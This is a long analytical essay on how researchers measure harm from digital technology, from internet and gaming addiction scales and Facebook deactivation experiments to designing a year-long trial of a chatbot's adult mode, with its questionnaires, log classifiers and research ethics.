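In the late 1990s, the psychologist Kimberly Young adapted the official criteria for pathological gambling into eight questions about internet use. She asked, for example, whether people needed more and more time online to feel satisfied, had tried and failed to cut back, or had lied about their use. Anyone who answered yes to five or more counted as dependent.

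Gambling is an awkward model for internet use. A gambler who has to bet more every month to feel the same excitement has a recognisable problem, but someone who spends more time online every month may have started a correspondence course or made a friend in another country. A person could also answer yes to five of Young's questions without having lost a job, a relationship or any sleep.

Clinicians later agreed on a narrower condition, gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization included in ICD-11 alongside compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. A person with gaming disorder loses control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite the harm. The pattern must seriously damage the person's family, social or working life, and normally last at least a year. ICD-11 groups gaming disorder with gambling disorder as an addictive behaviour, but has no diagnosis of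 addiction to social media, chatbots or the internet in general.

Even this narrower diagnosis was controversial. Before the WHO adopted it, Espen Aarseth and many other researchers argued that the evidence was poor, that the criteria drew too heavily on those for gambling and drug use, and that the diagnosis would stigmatise millions of healthy players. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and other clinicians replied that they were already treating patients who could not stop. They also pointed out that the diagnosis requires serious impairment, so it does not apply to someone who only plays a lot.

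Psychiatrists who say gaming disorder is real and critics who say surveys exaggerate it can both be right, because they are looking at different people. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 players have the disorder, and a questionnaire flags nine of them along with one in ten of the 990 healthy players. It flags 108 people, of whom 99 are healthy. The psychiatrists treat people like the other nine, while the critics object to a survey that reports 11% of players as addicted when the true rate is 1%.

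### Addicted to friends

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* (2021), Satchell, Fido and colleagues showed how easily a questionnaire can produce such numbers. They took published scales of problematic social media use and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends", which gave them 37 statements such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". The 807 participants, recruited through British universities, rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

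The scale passed the tests researchers usually apply. People gave similar answers four weeks later, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.86, and higher scorers spent more time with friends and took more risks with their health. Satchell and colleagues then used a scoring rule from the social media literature that classifies people as addicts if they answer 3 or higher on more than half of the statements. Since 3 means "neither agree nor disagree", someone who chose it for every statement would qualify. Under this rule, 69% of the participants counted as addicted to their friends. When the researchers rescored the same answers, requiring a 3 or higher on every statement, the figure fell to 0.62%, or five people.

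The usual tests could not expose the problem because they show only that a scale measures something consistently. A scale that measured sociability could pass them, since people who are sociable one month are usually sociable the next.

The satire does not show that every such scale is worthless. Its 37 statements fell into three groups. Statements about disruption to work, sleep and family averaged 2.37, so people mostly disagreed with them, while statements about thinking of friends and wanting to see them averaged 3.34. The answers therefore distinguished fondness for friends from disruption to daily life, but the scoring rule added the two together. A researcher who reported the disruption scores separately would have found much less to worry about.

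### Many ways to analyse one survey

Researchers have used the same large surveys of teenagers to study whether social media does harm and have reached different conclusions. One reason is that each researcher has to make many small choices. Suppose a survey has five questions about mood and three about screen use. A researcher can use any one mood question or the average of all five, which gives six options. Screen use has four options by the same count, and the researcher can adjust for family income or not. These choices alone allow 48 possible analyses, and most papers report only a few.

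Specification-curve analysis deals with this by running all the defensible analyses, or a large sample of them, and ordering the results from most negative to most positive. Readers can then see whether a finding holds across most of the analytic choices or depends on a few.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied the method in 2019 to three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. They counted more than 600 million defensible analyses for the British survey alone. Teenagers who used more digital technology tended to report slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being as technology use did, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

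Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and their co-authors replied that this average hid the harm. Orben and Przybylski had combined television with social media and boys with girls. Some of their control variables, such as a teenager's relationship with their parents, might be consequences of social media use. When Twenge and her colleagues reran the analysis for girls and social media only, they found associations several times larger.

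They also objected to judging importance by the percentage of variation explained, and they were clearly right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed compared with 10% of the rest. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but heavy use explains only 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed. Surveys of ordinary teenagers may also miss those at greatest risk. According to The Mental Elf, Fassi and colleagues conducted their review partly because little research covers adolescents with clinically significant symptoms.

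None of this can show whether social media caused any of the depression. A specification curve removes the suspicion that someone picked a convenient analysis, but not the confounding, because all 600 million analyses compare teenagers who chose to use their phones more with those who chose to use them less. If lonely girls turn to Instagram, every analysis will make it look worse than it is, and the bias may run the other way if popular girls use it most.

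### Paying people to leave Facebook

In 2018, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow offered randomly chosen Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. In results published in 2020, those who left scored about 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being than the comparison group. Their replies to text messages asking how they felt during the four weeks also showed an improvement, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

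Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, tested the same idea on a far larger scale with Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

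Those who stayed off Facebook for longer improved by 0.060 SD, which would move the average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Instagram users improved by 0.041 SD, but this result did not meet the team's preset threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. These figures are estimates for people who actually stayed away. Because some did not, the intention-to-treat effects would be slightly smaller, at about 0.05 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram.

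This is the best evidence in the field, and the effect is much smaller than earlier, smaller experiments had suggested. As with the centrefold study, the most dramatic result came from one of the smallest studies, an earlier experiment with 140 participants that found an improvement of 0.47 SD after a single week.

In the 2025 study, Allcott and colleagues also tried to estimate the same effects from their own data without using the random assignment, by comparing heavier and lighter users and by following people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This weakens both sides of the dispute over surveys, since neither could know which way its correlations were wrong.

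Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, nearly three times the average effect, as Twenge and Haidt would have predicted. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the difference between the age and sex groups could plausibly be chance (p = 0.062). Heavier users did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones, although one would expect them to if the harm came from time on the platform. The 2018 experiment had found larger benefits for people who were unhappy at the start, but the much larger study did not confirm that.

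### What a deactivation experiment leaves out

Studies of leaving Facebook cannot use a placebo. Participants knew that they had left, and many had surely read that social media was bad for them, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The 2025 team reduced this problem by asking the control group to leave for a week too, so that everybody thought of themselves as taking part in a study of deactivation. But the treatment group still knew it had been away for six weeks, and it had been promised $125 more. The improvement in happiness was equivalent to about one person in twenty moving up one step on a five-step scale, which is small enough that a little optimism or pleasure at the money could have produced it.

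The experiments were also short. They compared groups whose time away from Facebook differed by five weeks, and the effect of ten years on Facebook could be larger, smaller or quite different. The volunteers were not typical either. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and fewer than 1% completed the study. The researchers gave more weight to participants from under-represented groups, but they could not adjust for whatever makes someone willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week.

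What people do instead also matters. Phone records showed that those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. Those who left Instagram spent no more time offline. The study therefore estimates the effect of replacing Facebook or Instagram mostly with other apps, and provides little evidence about replacing them with offline activities, such as a walk or dinner with a friend.

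The hardest limitation to overcome is that each participant quit alone while their friends stayed on the platform. A girl who deletes Instagram may feel better because she stops comparing herself with others, and worse because she no longer hears about parties. If all her friends deleted it too, they would arrange parties some other way. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. An experiment on individuals cannot measure the effect of everyone leaving together. Veramendi (2026), in *Smartphones and children's mental health*, comes closer by studying a community that agreed to delay giving children phones.

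Governments have had to go further beyond the evidence than researchers have. *We don’t know how social media bans will affect youth* points out that experiments restricting social media use have excluded the young people the new bans cover. According to ScienceBlog, none of the 40 randomised experiments in that review included anyone under 16.

### The dispute over pooling the experiments

In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, one of the two reviewers who had found no link between non-violent pornography and aggression, pooled 27 social media experiments. He concluded that "mean effect sizes are no different from zero" (quoted in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*) and argued that this undermined the claim that cutting back on social media would improve teenagers' mental health.

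Zach Rausch and Jonathan Haidt criticized Ferguson's review in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, a series of three posts on After Babel. They said that Ferguson had used wrong effect sizes and sample sizes and had chosen studies inconsistently, and that the result would have been significant without these errors. Critics pointed out that Rausch and Haidt's own analysis took simple averages, so a study of 50 people counted as much as a study of 1,000. Part of the second post responds to these critics. Jané (2024), who admitted to knowing nothing about social media research, examined their statistics in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*.

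Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) gave a more useful reply in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. They dropped seven of Ferguson's studies because these had not asked anyone to cut back, and divided the rest by how long the reduction lasted. People who cut back for less than a week felt worse, and those who cut back for a week or more felt better. When Ferguson averaged the two kinds of study, the effects partly cancelled out. The explanation is plausible, since losing an app is annoying for the first few days. But Thrul and colleagues made this division after the results were known, and they had only about twenty studies.

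Later reviews have included more experiments. In the table, a positive number means that people felt better after cutting back.

| Analysis | Evidence | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, 2024 | 27 experiments | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Thrul and colleagues | Less than a week | −0.175 |
| Thrul and colleagues | A week or longer | +0.156 |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2025 | 32 articles, 5,544 people | +0.17 |
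| *Effect of Social Media Constraints*, 2026 | 35 experiments, 7,160 people | +0.22 for depression, +0.36 for well-being |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | One experiment, 17,802 people | +0.060 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | One experiment, 13,480 people | +0.041 |

The two newest reviews report fairly similar effects but disagree about what they mean. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, call their result "only weak support" for cutting back. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* presents similar effects as the basis for a public health strategy, and estimates that a short-term reduction in use could plausibly mitigate 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms worldwide. That worldwide estimate is hard to believe because most of the experiments lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age.

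The pooled effects are also about three times as large as the Facebook and Instagram effects, although those two experiments had more than four times as many participants as all 35 experiments in the 2026 review. This is probably partly because journals published too many small studies with striking results, and partly because students who cut back on every platform benefit more than adults who leave one for another.

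*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and their colleagues at Carleton University, with more than 870 young adults. In the first three, participants averaged nearly three hours of social media a day, and the researchers told some of them to limit their main apps to 30 minutes. Most went over the limit. They cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day, and their mental health did not improve. This is good evidence that telling people to cut back doesn't work, but it cannot show how keeping to the limit would have affected their mental health.

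In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), Ferguson still describes the power of social media time to predict young people's mental health as "basically zero" once other factors are taken into account. The experiments, however, suggest that adults who leave a platform for a few weeks feel a little better on average. It is still unknown whether that adds up to a serious harm over years of use.

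### What carries over to AI companions

The results from the Pittsburgh families should caution anyone planning a year-long study of AI companions, because the product will change during the study. If users become less lonely between month one and month twelve, they may have settled into a healthier habit, or the company may have released a better model. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by recruiting new users every few months. They can then compare someone who reaches six months of use in March with someone who reaches it in September, since both have used a companion for the same length of time but with different versions of the product. In a paper about young people, Mansfield et al. (2025) urge researchers to apply the lessons of social media research to AI.

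Researchers can use Satchell's joke as a routine check. When measuring dependence on an AI companion, they can give a comparison group the same statements about their closest human friend. Most people would be upset to lose a friend, so agreeing with "I would miss my companion" cannot be a symptom by itself. If companion users report more damage to their sleep, work or marriages than the comparison group reports from their friendships, that difference is a reason for concern.

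Deactivation experiments should in one respect work better for AI companions than for social media. A woman who gives up Replika for six weeks doesn't lose touch with human friends who still use it, so researchers can learn more about what the product itself was doing to her. But an experiment on individuals would not measure effects on other people. If a large share of the young men in a town had AI girlfriends, dating would change for everybody there, including those who had never used a chatbot.

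In other respects, AI companions will be harder to study. The woman can quickly replace Replika with another chatbot, just as people in the Pittsburgh control group got internet access on their own. She will also have read that AI companions are dangerous, or that they cure loneliness, and this may influence her answers.

A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. With two equal groups, researchers need about 1,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 SD, the average in Burnell's review. For an effect of 0.06 SD, the Facebook result, they need about 8,700. Few universities could recruit that many people who hold intimate conversations with an AI, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could invite them through its app.

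## Choosing the question, the comparison and the measures

A company can recruit 8,700 people and still learn little if its question is vague. "Are intimate AI conversations harmful?" is too vague to answer, because the answer depends on who is having the conversations, what they would otherwise be doing, and which part of their lives the researcher looks at. Researchers have to decide five things in advance: who takes part, what they receive, what to compare it with, what to measure, and how long to wait before measuring it.

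A usable question for OpenAI's adult mode would be whether offering sexual conversation on a general chatbot for twelve months changes the well-being of age-verified adults who ask for it, compared with offering them the same chatbot without it.

### The people, the offer and the year

The question covers adults who ask for the feature, because a launch would mostly affect them. The OpenAI and MIT experiment recruited a different group. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. They had to chat for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.32 minutes, so most did little more than they were paid to do. Recruiting only from companion apps would also be a mistake, because it would miss people who use general-purpose chatbots as companions. *Self-Expansion Through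 AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI socially, and 74.9% of the companions they named were general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Minors who get past the age check need a separate study.

The word "offering" is also deliberate, because a company can offer a feature to people at random but can't make them use it. The researcher also has to describe the offer precisely, including whether the chatbot speaks, remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a character. A tool that writes one explicit story and keeps no memory of it is a different treatment from a chatbot that plays a girlfriend and asks about the user's day. In the OpenAI and MIT experiment, one of the "personal" prompts was "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", which is personal but not romantic.

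A one-year study is a compromise between how long the harms people fear may take to appear and how long a company will wait for results. Five weeks is probably too short. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up a 2024 trial in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day. After five weeks, participants felt more attached but reported no measurable increase in dependence. Researchers should also survey people at one, three and six months so that they don't miss an effect that appears early and fades.

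The starting measurement has to come before the offer. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so any dependence that formed in that week counted toward the starting level. The average at that point was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little room to find an improvement.

### Compared with what?

Suppose that, after a year of sexual conversation with an AI, users average 58 on a well-being scale from 0 to 100. The invented figures below show what their average would have been if they had spent the year differently.

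| What they would have had instead | Average well-being | Effect of the sexual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56 | +2 |
| The same chatbot without sexual conversation | 59 | −1 |
| Pornography | 57 | +1 |
| Regular conversations with a person | 63 | −5 |

All four effects are correct, so a newspaper could report that the chatbot improves well-being or that it damages it, and cite the same users for either claim. A regulator who wants to ban AI companions needs the comparison with no AI, while a charity choosing between a companion app and volunteer visitors needs the comparison with a person. OpenAI was deciding whether to add sexual conversation to a product people already had, so it needs the comparison with the ordinary chatbot.

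A serious weakness of that comparison is that the ordinary chatbot may also become a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, participants' perceptions of it had moved towards their perceptions of their own companions. If both groups in a year-long trial grow equally dependent, the researcher will find no difference in dependence between them, and readers may wrongly conclude that neither product does harm.

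A third group could reveal the shared harm, but it is hard to arrange because some people told to avoid AI for a year will use it anyway. The 2024 trial instead had 60 people carry on using the internet and AI as they normally would. This is realistic and inexpensive, although normal use will have changed by the time anybody reads the results. It is still much better than having no such group. Fang and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly over four weeks, but everyone in their study had a chatbot, so they acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain the decrease.

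The comparison with pornography would show whether a chatbot that replies has effects that videos don't. The comparison with a person sets a high standard, because an AI companion could do much worse than a person and still help someone who has nobody to talk to.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the outcomes people worry about already have a standard questionnaire.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | What people report |
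|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | Feeling left out, lacking companionship, having no one to turn to |
| Social contact | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | How many relatives and friends they hear from, confide in and could ask for help |
| Depression | PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms over two weeks, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm |
| Anxiety | GAD-7 | Seven symptoms over two weeks, including worry they can't control |
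| Well-being | WHO-5 | How much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life |
| Emotional dependence | Affective dependence scale, 9 items, adapted to AI | Distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | Preoccupation, failure to cut back, disrupted tasks and sleep, hiding their use |
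| Relationship satisfaction | Couples Satisfaction Index, 4 items | How happy, warm, rewarding and satisfying the relationship is |
| Sexual satisfaction | Global Measure of Sexual Satisfaction, 5 items | Whether sex with their partner is good or bad, pleasant or unpleasant, and so on |

Psychologists wrote the loneliness scale, which includes the statement "I can find companionship when I want it", before anyone had an AI companion. A man with an AI girlfriend can truthfully agree, and his loneliness score will fall even if he has not spoken to another person for days. Researchers should tell participants whether to count the AI, and ideally have them answer once counting it and once not.

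The Lubben scale, which the OpenAI and MIT team used to measure socialising, counts people rather than hours of contact. Someone who used to see three friends every week and now sees the same three once a month gets the same score. A study of displacement therefore also needs a diary, or a few questions about the previous day, to measure how much time participants spend with other people.

The depression and anxiety questionnaires work well for spotting people who are unwell, but a healthy adult scores near zero on both and has little room to improve. The WHO-5 consists of five positive statements, and most people's scores on it can rise or fall. It also mentions neither AI nor other people, so every group in the trial can answer it in the same way. People without a chatbot couldn't meaningfully answer a dependence scale. For these reasons the WHO-5 is a good choice of main outcome, but it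 would miss a user who became quite dependent and remained cheerful.

If a participant has a partner, the researcher should survey the partner too. Suppose a husband reports that his marriage has improved since he started using adult mode. He may be happier because he no longer asks his wife for anything, while she is unhappier because he comes to bed at two in the morning. The study can detect this if she answers the same four questions separately, at the start and after a year. She also has less reason than he does to make excuses for his habit. But this method only covers couples who both agreed to take part, so it will miss men who hide their use from their wives, and hidden use may well be the most harmful kind.

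### Leaving room for good news

Sexual conversation might teach people something, make them less ashamed, or help them tell a partner what they want. A researcher who doubts this can easily include a few questions to check.

Which benefit a study measures matters as much as which harm. Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. Groups closer to the AI scored higher on relatedness, the sense of care, closeness and belonging that a relationship provides, but loneliness barely differed between groups. A company could therefore advertise its companion with the relatedness scores while a critic called it useless based on the loneliness scores. Loneliness is the better measure of benefit, because it is a problem people have in the rest of their lives, whereas feeling cared for by an AI is nearly the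 same thing as feeling close to it. But the survey can't show that closeness does nothing for loneliness, because users had chosen their own level of involvement.

### Dependence scales and the old mistake

AI researchers have largely borrowed their measures of dependence from research on earlier technologies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes scales adapted from questionnaires about addiction to social media, smartphones and the internet, and others that researchers created themselves. It warns that some of these scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence. A programmer whose chatbot goes down the night before a deadline and a widower whose AI companion goes down on his wedding anniversary will both agree that they feel anxious without it, but only the widower has the emotional dependence that worried OpenAI's advisers.

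The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has the same origins, according to Suh and colleagues. They dropped two of its eleven items, on irritability when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut back, because both overlapped with their measure of dependence. This was sensible. In studies that keep every item, dependence and problematic use will correlate partly because people answer nearly the same question twice. Suh and colleagues also changed the response scale, so no published cut-off applies to their scores.

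Their main finding has a similar problem. Among 114 adults, those who wanted more from AI, whether company, escape, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. But the original scale counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so people who use AI for their feelings will score higher even if they fully control their use. Purpose may matter more than frequency, as the paper concludes, but a scale without that item would be a fairer test.

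The most direct criticism came from the 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which found no evidence of true attachment or addiction to chatbots. Before accepting either label, they checked what each of the 12 studies had measured. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone you want to stay near, turn to in distress, rely on as a base for exploring the world, and miss when separated. Dolan reports that the team found researchers blurring attachment, dependence and addiction. Researchers who wrote internet scales had once confused enthusiasm with illness in much the same way, and the satirical scale for addiction to friends was designed to repeat that confusion.

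The review can't be relied on to cover every study in the field. Impram's team had to reconstruct the list of studies because the records of the original search had not survived, and they describe the list as non-exhaustive. The argument about definitions doesn't depend on the list being complete.

Some people do report losing control of their chatbot use. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied online posts by people who thought they had a problem with role-play, AI companions or asking endless questions. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the 334 posts and comments described repeated failures to quit and chatbots that dominated people's thoughts. Posts like these can't show how common the problem is or what caused it, but a questionnaire that dropped every addiction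 item would miss these people.

A practical approach is to report fondness, loss of control and damage to daily life as three separate scores. Another is to ask people repeatedly how much they want the chatbot and how much they enjoy it. Wanting it more while enjoying it less looks like compulsion rather than affection. *When the market asks no price* cites an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which 23.4% of participants showed this pattern. About 25% would show it if wanting and enjoyment each rose or fell at random, so the figure means little unless it is compared with the share in a control group.

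### What the logs add

People are poor at reporting how much they use their devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) pooled 106 results from studies that had both kinds of data. Self-reported use correlated with logged use at only 0.38, so it accounted for about 14% of the variation in the logs. Scores on problematic-use questionnaires correlated with logged use at 0.25, which is less of a concern because problematic use is supposed to be different from heavy use. A study that relies on people's own estimates of their hours therefore measures exposure badly, and the errors may depend on mood if unhappy users overestimate.

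A developer can study participants' chat logs if they consent. The time spent chatting doesn't show whether a conversation was an explicit story or about a dying mother, so OpenAI built software that sorts conversations by content without anyone having to read them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey". Five broad classifiers detect themes such as loneliness and dependence, and the other twenty run only if a relevant broad one detects its theme.

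The classifiers are good at finding where emotional conversation is concentrated. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most rarely triggered the majority of the classifiers, while a few did so in more than half of their conversations. About 400 users had also answered a survey, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but OpenAI had otherwise checked them only against a small set of internal examples.

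When the classifier examines one message at a time, a single flagged message flags the whole conversation, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, then among chats in which nothing emotional happened, it will flag about 10% of those with ten messages and 87% of those with 200. People with AI companions have very long chats. Phang and colleagues recognised this bias and ran an analysis that adjusted for it.

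When a condition is rare, as with gaming disorder, a large share of the cases flagged can be false positives. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and said it had to tolerate some false positives to find such cases. If the software wrongly flagged just 0.07% of unattached users, nearly half of the people counted in that estimate would be false positives.

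Even a perfect classifier would measure only what people type. A user may type "I can't live without you" as part of a role-play, while someone who does depend on the chatbot may never mention it. Some classifiers measure only what the chatbot says, and it may be affectionate because its designers made it so. Classifiers also don't correct for self-selection. On the live ChatGPT platform, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text did. When the experiment assigned people to voice or text at random, text produced more of the emotional signals. Much of the difference on the live platform was probably due to who chose to use voice and what they used it for.

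### Tests of the model

OpenAI already publishes an "emotional reliance" score for its models, which measures how often their replies in difficult conversations comply with company policy on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October version, seven weeks later. The model's replies had changed a great deal, but the test involved no users, so it can't show whether any user became less dependent.

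Later tests use simulated people who keep a conversation going and try to draw out bad replies. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August model scored 0.961 for emotional reliance against 0.989 for its predecessor, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. Its self-harm score fell significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real traffic. OpenAI says that error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. If simulated conversations can't reliably predict how the model will respond to real people, they are a very weak guide to how those people will feel a year later.

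A reply that passes the test could still have the opposite of its intended effect. If a user says that she prefers the chatbot to people, and it replies warmly that she deserves human friends too, she may ring a friend, or she may decide that nobody else is so considerate and talk to it for another three hours. Judging the replies is also hard. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time about which were desirable.

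The scores are still useful in a study of users. The model will change during the year, and the researcher could use the scores to track how each version given to participants behaved.

### What to write down in advance

The OpenAI and MIT team rightly preregistered its questions, but it named four main outcomes without choosing one as primary. Comparing two voice conditions with text, and two kinds of task with open conversation, on each of four outcomes gives 16 tests, so at least one could easily be significant by chance. A study of adult mode should name one primary outcome, such as the difference in WHO-5 scores after twelve months between everyone offered the feature and everyone not offered it. The researchers can report dependence, loneliness and the partner's answers as secondary outcomes.

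The researchers should also state the smallest effect that would matter before the results are in, so that anyone who disagrees can say so. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations left people lonelier than open-ended ones at the same amount of use, with a p-value of 0.02, but the difference was at most about 0.04 SD. Few people would redesign a product over a difference that small. WHO-5 scores typically have an SD of about 20 points, and clinicians often treat a change of 10 points in one person as meaningful. If one user in five fell by 10 points and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 2 points, or 0.1 SD. That seems a reasonable threshold.

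Without such a line, a company can present a weak study as good news. Suppose a trial of 500 people finds an average fall of half a point, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −4 to +3. The result is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a fall of 4 points, twice the smallest fall that would matter. A trial of 8,000 people with the same average would have an interval from about −1.4 to +0.4, which rules out a fall of 2 points or more.

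The plan should also name a small number of subgroups, such as people who were lonely at the start and people with partners. Fang and colleagues found more loneliness and emotional dependence among participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender, which may be relevant to the design of romantic companions. They found this while exploring many characteristics, so a new study would have to name it in advance to test it properly. To detect harm to a vulnerable minority that nobody has thought to name, the plan should also compare the share of people in each study group whose well-being falls by 10 points or more. Some people's well-being will fall that far in any year because they get divorced or lose their jobs. If the share is 10% without sexual conversation and 12% with it, that is one extra person in every fifty.

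Finally, the developer should write down what it will do with each result. It might commit to keeping adult mode off if the whole confidence interval for the effect on average well-being lies below −2 points, and to not treating average well-being as a reason to keep it off if the whole interval lies above −2. If the interval includes −2, adult mode would stay off while the trial recruits more people. The developer could also commit to removing memory or romantic characters and testing again if two extra people in a hundred had a large fall in well-being, even if the average user was fine.

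## What may ethically be done to participants

Ethics boards, which review research on people before it starts, are least likely to allow trials of intimate AI conversations on the people most likely to be harmed by them. A trial can therefore be safe for its participants and still make these conversations seem safer than they are for people who were excluded.

Suppose that a sexual chatbot has no effect on 95% of the adults who ask for it, but makes one in five of the other 5% seriously depressed. An ethics board approves a trial that offers the chatbot to half of its 8,000 participants, on condition that it leaves out the vulnerable 5%. The trial finds no harm, the company launches the feature to a million people, and 10,000 of them become seriously depressed. If the trial had included the vulnerable people, it would have offered the chatbot to about 200 of them, and about 40 would have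 become seriously depressed.

An ethics board should refuse a trial that would harm 40 people for the benefit of strangers, even if it would spare 10,000 others, unless the 40 understand the risk and accept it. Excluding vulnerable people from the trial does not protect them if the company then advertises its product as safe for adults. The result would apply only to the kind of people the trial admitted, so a company that screens its participants would have to screen its customers in the same way.

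### When a researcher may assign people a risk

US research rules define minimal risk as no more than the risk of daily life or of a routine medical or psychological examination. A few five-minute chats about treasured memories would probably meet that definition, but a year of sexual conversation with a companion that remembers everything probably would not, since OpenAI's own advisers expected it to make people dependent. The risk is probably more than minimal even for a man who already has an AI girlfriend and runs it every day, just as it would be for a researcher to give casino chips to someone who gambles every day.

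A board can approve a riskier study if the likely benefits, including the knowledge gained, justify the risk. Researchers also need equipoise to assign people to conditions at random. Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise exists when experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if the doctor running the trial favors one.

OpenAI's advisers unanimously opposed adult mode, but they were one panel, and some of their strongest fears concerned minors and users at risk of suicide. Experts do disagree about whether a healthy forty-year-old who asks for the feature should have it. Few clinicians would recommend an erotic companion to someone who attempted suicide last month, so researchers should not randomly assign such a person to use one. They should exclude people at risk of suicide but still admit those who are only lonely, or they will learn little about the users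 who matter most.

Participants also have to give informed consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that study participants provide a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks even when these are low. Here, researchers must tell participants that they could become attached to the AI or lose access to it, and who might read their conversations. Both groups should get the same warning, because a warning about dependence could itself make people report more of it.

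Consent that a participant gives in January may no longer be adequate by December. By then he may love his AI companion, and his wish to stay in the trial may be a sign of the dependence that the researchers are trying to detect. The researchers should have a person, rather than the chatbot, ask for his consent again every few months.

### Volunteers, minors and debriefing in pornography research

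Pornography researchers faced many of the same problems. An early example is the 1970 US commission's study of whether men tire of pornography. *Is Pornography a Problem?* (Howard, Liptzin and Reifler, 1973) describes how the researchers advertised around Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for male volunteers aged 21 to 23 and gave them personality tests. Twenty-three men then spent 90 minutes a day with pornography for 15 days. *Pornography*, a report of the experiment in the American Journal of Psychiatry, adds that psychological tests found no lasting effect except boredom, immediately or eight weeks later.

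Checking on the men two months later was good practice, and many later experimenters did not do it. But with only 23 men exposed and nine in the comparison group, the study was far too small to show that the exposure was safe. If pornography seriously harmed one man in fifty, there would be a 63% chance that none of the 23 would be affected.

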